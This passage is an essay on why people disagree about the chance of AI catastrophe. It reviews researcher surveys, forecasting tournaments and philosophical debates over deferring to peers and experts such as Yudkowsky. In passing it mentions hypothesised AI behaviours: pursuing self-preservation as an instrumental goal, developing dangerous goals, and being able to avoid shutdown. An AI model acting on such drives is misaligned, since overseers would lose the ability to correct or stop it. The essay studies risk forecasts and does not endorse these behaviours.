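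Many respondents did not know basic AI safety terms. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. It is central to many arguments for AI catastrophe, but 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew scalable oversight well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. The safety researchers knew less than the others about some standard machine-learning methods.

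Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the literature rather than from rejecting its premises, but the evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and denying that the risks are overstated was 0.23, which would account for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation may also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety.

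Field also had participants read a short, randomly assigned passage and then rate the same statements again. Three passages warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this stage, and the reading took less than five minutes, so the experiment cannot show how longer study would affect opinions.

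### The 2023 survey and its critics

The most widely quoted figure comes from a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. AI Impacts asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, with no deadline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports 1,321 answers to this version of the question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave much higher numbers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

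Other respondents received slightly different versions of the question. The median was again 5% for catastrophe within the next 100 years, but 10% for catastrophe caused by a human inability to control AI. Losing control is only one way in which AI could cause a catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the gap suggests that the exact numbers are not very meaningful.

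Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects AI researchers' objections to a survey by AI Impacts. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main American association, declined to take part, objecting that many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some told respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven took part and regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell pointed out that the survey had not included the main conferences on AI ethics. Other critics noted that some of AI Impacts' funding came from effective altruist organisations concerned about existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking researchers for a probability treats them as able to foresee the future and hides how uncertain they are.

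Another worry, raised by a commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), is that unconcerned researchers ignored the invitation, since only 15% of those invited replied. Self-selection can affect the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that attendees at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% on an adapted version of the same question before the event began.

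Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers many of these objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and AI Impacts paid people to take part. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Half the respondents also answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation, before any about extinction.

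Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, and they had discussed the subject a few times at most, so few of them can have joined the survey to promote a cause. This is a good answer to the charge that activists inflated the median. But it also means many people gave a probability for something they had hardly considered, which supports Dietterich's complaint that most respondents were not doing a careful risk analysis.

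Grace accepts that the forecasts are rough, that experts who disagree this much must on average be fairly inaccurate as individuals, and that the question does not separate extinction from disempowerment. People may also write 5% when they mean something far smaller. In one experiment, forecasters first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Grace replies that this is a single surprising result, and that someone who means a tiny number would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%.

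She also thinks her survey is better than the one by O'Donovan and colleagues, and gives their response rate as 4%, although they report 7.6%. Of the 99,516 people they invited, 7.6% started the survey, but only about 4% gave answers that the team used. The comparable figures for the 2023 survey are 15% who started and 14% who reached the last question.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In July 2025, Grace told a forum user who had asked for newer surveys that the 2024 results should be out soon (AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*). Papers from March 2026 still use the 2023 edition for comparison.

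### A tournament of forecasters

Surveys record what people think before anyone argues with them, but the Forecasting Research Institute studied what they think afterwards. Between June and October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another, with rewards for accuracy and good arguments. Some participants were experts on particular threats, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions.

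The two groups remained far apart. The median expert gave about a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Individual forecasts differed far more than these medians did. The middle 90% ranged from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven forecasts of exactly zero.

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, but superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to what happened.

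| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average of the four | 9.7% | 24.6% |

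The experts did better on AI but worse on climate technology, about which both groups were too optimistic. The four AI results are closely related, because anyone who underestimated language models would probably have missed all of them. A forecaster can be wrong about how quickly AI improves but right about whether it will kill everyone, because that also depends on what goals AI systems have and how people respond.

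The institute wanted to know whether more accurate forecasters held different views about long-term risk, but the correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of existential risk were all close to zero. On these results, neither Ada nor Ben could cite a good short-term record as evidence for their view of the risk this century. More outcomes will be known in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

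### Eight weeks of argument

A smaller project in April and May 2023 examined why the gap persists. The organisers recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This is narrower than the outcome in the AI Impacts survey, because it excludes futures in which humans survive in large numbers but have permanently lost control.

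The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. This small convergence was not all due to argument. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The organisers tested four explanations for the disagreement. One was that participants had not tried hard enough, were not good enough, or did not understand each other. The evidence was moderately against this. Each participant spent 25 to 100 hours on the project, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

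Another explanation was that the two sides expected different things to happen by 2030. Participants searched for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds, but found none that would resolve much of the disagreement. The best was whether an organisation that tests AI models, now called METR, would find before 2030 that an AI system had dangerous autonomous abilities, such as the ability to avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

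The average is small partly because the answers that would change someone's mind most are often the ones they think unlikely. In the organisers' example, a concerned participant at 25% sees a one-in-five chance of some reassuring event. The participant would drop to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. A single event could therefore bring the two sides much closer, though neither side expects this.

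The idea that the groups differ about the long term had more support. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years. Much of the dispute about 2100 therefore seems to be about how soon AI will far surpass humans and whether society will respond well enough before then. But the thousand-year question also covered harms milder than extinction, so the closer agreement does not show what probability the sceptics would give to extinction alone. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals and how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone.

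The organisers also found signs of the last explanation, that the two sides have different worldviews. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The concerned group was also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments.

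Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) found a similar pattern in public debate. In *Why They Disagree*, they used several language models to extract the premises behind opinions that guests expressed on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, they compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones. The two sides mostly disagreed about causes and forecasts, and seldom about present facts or values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They differ over how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure.

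The method is limited because most of the arguments left at least one premise unstated, and the models had to infer it. Podcast guests may also give public reasons other than the ones that persuaded them. Still, two very different methods led to the same broad finding, that Ada and Ben are more likely to disagree about what AI will do than about how bad a catastrophe would be.

### Are these people peers?

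Many respondents to the large surveys of AI researchers are not familiar enough with the arguments to meet Kelly's definition of a peer. They know how to build AI systems, but some have barely considered whether such systems could cause a catastrophe. The podcast guests had often thought about this at length but never had to show that they understood the other side.

The summit attendees were probably about equally familiar with the subject, but nobody compared their forecasting skill, and few of them shared Ben's view. The tournament provides better evidence about skill, because experts and superforecasters did equally well on the questions that have been settled. But this result compares group averages across many subjects, so it does not show that any particular expert and superforecaster are equally good at judging AI risk.

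The participants in the eight-week project come closest to being peers in Kelly's sense, because they had time to examine the arguments and both sides could explain what the other believed. But they were not perfectly matched. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, though some of the experts had presumably studied the subject before. Most of the sceptics had proven forecasting records, while the project's funder and others in the effective altruism movement recommended the concerned participants. The organisers also chose the 22 people because they disagreed, so the even split does not show how common each view would be among everyone who had studied the question as carefully.

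## Whether to defer to experts about AI catastrophe

Someone who reads a survey of experts on AI catastrophe has a harder problem than Ada, who disagrees with one person she knows well. The survey's reader faces thousands of strangers, many of whom have hardly considered the question. One policy for such cases is epistemic modesty, which means basing your credence on those of peers and experts and counting your own judgement as one vote. Gregory Lewis defended a strong form of it in his 2017 Effective Altruism Forum essay *In defence of epistemic modesty*, and the discussion below the essay soon turned to AI risk.

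### Counting yourself as one vote

Lewis imagines two equally good judges, Adam and Beatrice, who have argued at length about whether a tree is an oak. Adam's credence is still 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. Oliver has not seen the tree, but he knows their credences and that they are equally good judges. His best answer is the average, 0.6, and if he does this for 10,000 trees, his mean error will be smaller than if he always sides with one of them. Lewis says Adam and Beatrice should do the same, because they also know that neither is the better judge. He says this does not ignore what Adam saw in the leaves, because Adam's 0.8 already reflects it and giving it further weight would count it twice.

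Kelly would object that Adam can examine the tree and Oliver cannot. Lewis still does better in the long run, unless Adam can somehow tell which trees he has judged better than Beatrice.

So far, Lewis mostly agrees with Elga, but they differ over how many peers people have. John Halstead pointed out in a comment under the essay that giving peers equal weight requires nothing of someone who has no peers or cannot identify them. So Lewis also needs to claim that on most questions of practical importance, people can find many others at least as well placed to judge. His rule of thumb is to find the relevant experts, believe them if they agree, and have little confidence in any answer if they do not. Experts on AI catastrophe disagree, so the rule would count against near-certainty in either direction, but it would not help anyone choose between credences of 5% and 30%.

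A problem with modesty is that if everyone deferred, nobody would discover the experts' mistakes. Lewis proposes keeping two credences. Ada can argue in public for the 50% she reaches by her own lights, and look for evidence that would persuade others, while making plans on a lower all-things-considered credence. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own theories but thinks that if he were made dictator he should carry out the consensus policy.

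A commenter on Lewis's essay divides the own-lights credence further, into the credence your model of the subject implies and the credence you hold after allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. Ada's model might imply 70%, and her doubts about it might bring her down to 50% before she has heard from Ben.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who with Nick Bostrom did most to develop and popularise the worry that AI could destroy humanity, thinks that modesty ignores evidence. He reconstructs modesty as a principle called Rule M. Suppose you believe that you reason better than average. Cranks and fundamentalists believe the same about themselves. Under Rule M, you should estimate your reliability from the average for everyone who believes this, ignoring whatever sets you apart. Yudkowsky objects that people who are dreaming often believe they are awake. If a third of those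 who believe they are awake are dreaming, then under Rule M you should think there is a one-in-three chance that you are asleep now.

He also asks why modest people do not believe in God, as most of humanity does. If they may reject that majority's opinion, they are deciding for themselves when to defer, which modesty was supposed to prevent.

Yudkowsky would rather use everything he knows about his own reliability, including the time he has spent practising calibration and learning about common biases. He does defer to particular people when experience has taught him to. He once spent two months on a teaching script that his colleague Anna Salamon had advised against. After it failed, he began to hesitate before disagreeing with her.

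The dreaming example resembles Kelly's point that people who feel equally certain may not be equally justified. But Yudkowsky's appeal to training would also fit Elga's rule, because Ada can know, without relying on any argument about AI, that she has practised forecasting and Ben has not.

His objections are weaker against Lewis's view, which does not ask anyone to ignore such differences. Lewis weighs people by their knowledge, intelligence and track record. He puts the probability of theism at only about 0.1, because most believers did not reach their belief independently and better-informed people are more often atheists. He would accept a record of outperforming experts as a reason for confidence, but he does not think Yudkowsky's circle has one. A reader suggested that Yudkowsky test this by entering a forecasting tournament.

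Zvi Mowshowitz takes a harder line than Yudkowsky in *Against Modesty’s Bailey*. He accepts that other people's opinions are evidence, but says that an opinion can stop being evidence once you have thought enough about both the question and why the person holds it. Kelly held a similar view in his first paper, but in his second he allowed that even someone with a correct proof should lose some confidence when a colleague rejects it. Ada may be wrong about AI, and she may also have misunderstood why Ben disagrees.

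### Weak arguments from AI researchers

Halstead offered AI risk as a counterexample to modesty. He found many of the arguments he had heard from AI researchers very weak, and thought he should stop counting those researchers as peers on the subject. Lewis replied that he would move toward the sceptical researchers even if their reasons seemed inadequate, because people who follow experts generally do better than people who follow a non-expert. He admitted that it is hard to tell who has expertise on AI risk, and how much they have. But he argued that if disagreement alone were enough reason to stop treating people as peers, a crank who rejected a theorem about infinity could conclude that all mathematicians were fools.

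Another commenter doubted that the two groups were so far apart. They read an earlier survey as showing that AI researchers and effective altruists gave similar probabilities, but that researchers were more inclined to ignore anything with less than about a 10% chance. If so, someone could adopt the researchers' probabilities without adopting their lack of concern.

Halstead developed his side in a later essay, using the example of Geoff, who relies on homeopathy when he thinks about medicine. Everyone agrees that this is a reason to trust Geoff less about whether sleeping pills work. Halstead sees no reason why it should stop counting when Geoff uses homeopathy to argue about sleeping pills. He denies that he would be favouring his own opinion because it is his. He would trust Geoff less because homeopathy is unscientific, and if he were wrong about that, he ought not to.

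Halstead's advice has the same structure and weakness as Kelly's right-reasons view. Someone who is wrong about the science can follow it as confidently as someone who is right. Halstead grants that an opponent of free trade could use it to dismiss every trade economist, but he blames the bad reasoning rather than the advice that lets people reason for themselves. Elga would count Geoff's views on other medical questions against him, but would not let Ada judge Ben by her reasoning on the question they dispute.

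A better reason to discount some AI researchers is that many do not know the arguments well, as Field's survey showed. A reader can check for this without first deciding who is right. The check must apply equally to people who are worried, and Lewis says he would also discount poor reasoners who agree with him. Applying the check would probably not change the AI Impacts median, since the least engaged respondents also gave 5%.

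Halstead later doubted that researchers' success in producing AI research shows they can forecast where AI will lead over decades.

### Ann, Beth and AI timelines

The equal weight view allows more firmness than Lewis does, because of how Elga thinks people identify their peers. He imagines Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of politics who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also discussed whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain dying infants, and how much rights matter in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions. So even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion itself, she expects Beth to be wrong if they disagree about it. Beth is therefore not her peer on that question, and Ann need not give her equal weight. If Ann thinks Beth is wrong often enough on the related questions, Beth's disagreement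 should even make her more confident.

Ada may have a similar opinion of Ben. They have probably discussed AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will match or surpass human abilities, and how likely AI systems are to develop dangerous goals. If she thinks he is wrong about these, she can expect him to be wrong about catastrophe too. If she gives her own credence 75% of the weight and his 25%, her new credence is 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 2%, or 38%. The weights are illustrative, and Elga offers no such formula. Applying them to log-odds instead would give about 27%.

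Ben can do the same. If he thinks Ada is wrong about timelines and gives her credence a quarter of the weight, he moves from 2% to 14%. Both have then followed the rule, but they remain 24 percentage points apart.

Elga's view would not necessarily let Ada dismiss every critic this way. To the objection that it amounts to listening only to people who already agree with you, he replies that people's opinions do not divide so neatly. Someone who differs from you on a few related questions may still be almost as likely as you to be right about a new one, and you must then move your opinion a good deal toward theirs. He also thinks everyone should hear opposing arguments with an open mind, whatever weight they give to the disagreement itself.

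A further objection is that Beth also disputes the related questions, so Ann is not entitled to assume she is right about them and should instead treat the whole cluster as one large issue and ask how reliable Beth would seem with all of it set aside. Elga replies that this question has no answer, because Ann would have to set aside so much of her moral and political outlook that she would have no definite opinion left about Beth's judgement in ethics. He accepts that it can have an answer in shallower disagreements. If Ann and Beth differed only about abortion and a few closely linked questions, they might well be peers about the whole cluster.

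Disagreements about AI often look more like the shallower case. Sceptics and pessimists tend to agree about what AI can do now and how terrible extinction would be. Ada can set aside everything she and Ben dispute about AI, including timelines and dangerous goals, and still compare how well they have judged other technologies. If she finds no difference, she loses her reason for keeping 75% of the weight on her own view. Some difficulty remains because the two sides also differ over how far to trust long theoretical arguments, which affects whose judgement looks better.

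Ada has a stronger case for demoting Ben when events have settled one of the related questions. Mowshowitz recounts that Leopold Aschenbrenner once asked Yudkowsky why he was not moving toward the view of the many smart people who expected advanced AI around 2050. Yudkowsky replied that he did not consider them his epistemic peers. In August 2021, Aschenbrenner still put the chance of AI at roughly human level by 2070 at only 25%, but he later predicted it for 2027. Progress since then has favoured Yudkowsky's shorter timelines. Still, the results of the forecasting tournament suggest that being right about how fast AI improves is weak evidence of being right about whether it will kill everyone.

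### Readers who have not studied the arguments

These ways of resisting experts are little help to someone who has only read the headlines and, like the outsider, knows only that able people disagree. Kelly defends standing firm only for people who have examined the evidence thoroughly, so his view doesn't justify this reader in ignoring a survey. Mowshowitz similarly describes modesty as a method for when you cannot give a question enough attention, which he says is most of the time.

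It is less clear when someone has done enough work to stop deferring. Lewis sets a high standard. He imagines a person who has studied macroeconomics for months and sides with one camp of economists. An outsider who already knew that economists were divided would learn almost nothing from this amateur's opinion, and Lewis thinks the amateur should give it equally little weight. Kelly does not specify an amount of study, but a few weeks of reading essays about AI would hardly count as thorough scrutiny when experts on both sides have spent years on the subject.

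### When many opinions count as few

Suppose Ada has 99 peers. On the equal weight view, her own careful thinking would seem to count for only one part in a hundred. Elga accepts this if the others really are her peers and have judged the question independently. If 99 people who are as good as Ada at arithmetic all get the same answer, and it differs from hers, she should become extremely confident that they are right. Elga cites an effect usually credited to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If each of 99 people has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time.

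Elga notes that a rule for many peers would have to consider how independently they reached their conclusions, but he does not work one out. Statistics offers a simple version. Suppose that n people make errors of the same typical size, and that the correlation between any two people's errors is r, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. Averaging their estimates then removes as much error as averaging this number of independent ones:

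n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If 100 respondents' errors correlate at 0.2, their average carries only as much information as the average of about 4.8 independent respondents (100/20.8). Adding more respondents hardly helps, because this number can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, and here that limit is 5. Averaging 100 independent estimates would cut the typical error to a tenth, but with this correlation it falls only to just under half. The 0.2 is an assumption, chosen to show how strong the effect can be. Researchers who have read the same few books, or who all tend to expect the world to change slowly, could easily make correlated errors about AI.

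Ada deserves more weight than the others only if her errors are less correlated with theirs than theirs are with each other. If her errors are equally correlated, she still deserves about a hundredth of the weight. If they were entirely independent, she would deserve about a sixth, because the others' opinions are equivalent to five independent ones. She has read the same papers as the others, so her share should probably be closer to a hundredth.

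Deference can also lead people to count the same opinion more than once. In Lewis's example, Adam's own-lights credence is 0.8, while Beatrice and Charlie each have 0.4, so the average is about 0.53. But suppose Beatrice has already moved to 0.6 after talking to Adam, and Charlie averages her new credence with Adam's and his own. He gets 0.6, because he has counted Adam's opinion one and a half times. Lewis therefore recommends that people publish their own-lights credences and use their all-things-considered ones for private decisions. If a survey asks only for a probability, readers can't tell which kind each respondent gave.

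Even people who have thought independently may not be representative. Lewis observes that most philosophers are atheists but most philosophers of religion are theists. Studying the arguments might lead people to theism, but believers are also more likely to choose the subject. A doctoral student who researches AI risk raises the same concern about AI safety researchers in *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*. These researchers have spent the most time on the arguments, but they chose the field because they were worried, and working in it may have biased them further. This selection affects AI researchers in general less, but many who dismiss the danger do not seem to have considered the arguments carefully.

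The student responds by giving most weight to experts who clearly understand the case against their own position, especially when those experts disagree with their close associates. Another person from Yudkowsky's institute who agrees with Yudkowsky would hardly change the student's mind. Concessions are more informative, and the student thinks many sceptics, read closely, accept much of what the pessimists say. The student gives this as a reason for not ruling out very high estimates of the risk.

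### How much weight Yudkowsky deserves

Yudkowsky has probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else, and he considers catastrophe almost certain. Ben Garfinkel argues in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who has spent a long time on the subject.

Garfinkel bases this on Yudkowsky's record. In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In 2008 he expected a few programmers with little computing power to have a deep insight that would suddenly transform the world, but progress since then has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel says that he cherry-picked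 these cases and that a full review would look better for Yudkowsky, but he takes them as signs of a tendency toward dramatic and overconfident predictions.

Elga's rule would permit this kind of argument because it relies on an adviser's answers to other questions, not on his answer to the disputed one. But a selective list of errors cannot show how Yudkowsky compares with other experts, whose old predictions Garfinkel did not examine. In later reflections under *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel concedes that he did not adequately support his conclusion about how much people should defer, but he still thinks the record shows a bias.

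Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that a mixed record comes with breaking new ground, and that many experts have no embarrassing predictions because they never made bold ones. He would correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then give Yudkowsky's general outlook substantial weight, since he thinks deference is most useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously. Garfinkel answers that unusually original thinkers don't necessarily have unusually accurate credences. The first person to take a theory seriously may be too attached to it, or may have believed it before the evidence justified it. This is a good reply when the question is what probability to adopt, but Ngo's point is still a reason to read Yudkowsky's arguments.

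Garfinkel thinks it would be better to use the average view of intelligent people who have spent a reasonable amount of time on AI risk, though he warns that selection may make this group too pessimistic. Its members' views may also be less independent than they look. In 2022, Yudkowsky published an essay saying that humanity was almost certainly doomed, which provoked a strong reaction even though it contained little new argument. Garfinkel infers that many people respond to what Yudkowsky believes as well as to his reasons.

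### Are the probabilities worth anything?

All these proposals assume that people's probabilities contain some information about the risk. A credence is evidence only if the person would probably have given a different one had the risk been different. AI-risk credences may not meet this condition. In the experiment Grace discusses, changing the format of the question lowered people's probabilities of extinction nearly a million-fold. The survey median of 5% may also partly reflect a number people choose when they have no idea.

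*Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, written by a student, puts the chance of permanent catastrophe between 0.1% and 95% if AI reaches human level within 10 to 40 years. Giving such a wide range is more candid than giving a single figure, but the range is compatible with almost any policy. The student also asks how people should make decisions if they cannot use numbers at all.

Others reply that decisions depend on these numbers whether or not anyone states them. In the comments under Garfinkel's post, Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, considers someone who could work on preventing a pandemic that would end humanity. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone anyway, preventing the pandemic matters in only one case out of 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, the work keeps more than half its value. This person therefore needs to know whether to believe Yudkowsky, but has much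 less need to choose between Ada and Ben. Ada and Ben's disagreement matters far more to someone deciding how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe, because the same precautions could be 25 times as valuable if the risk is 50% rather than 2%.
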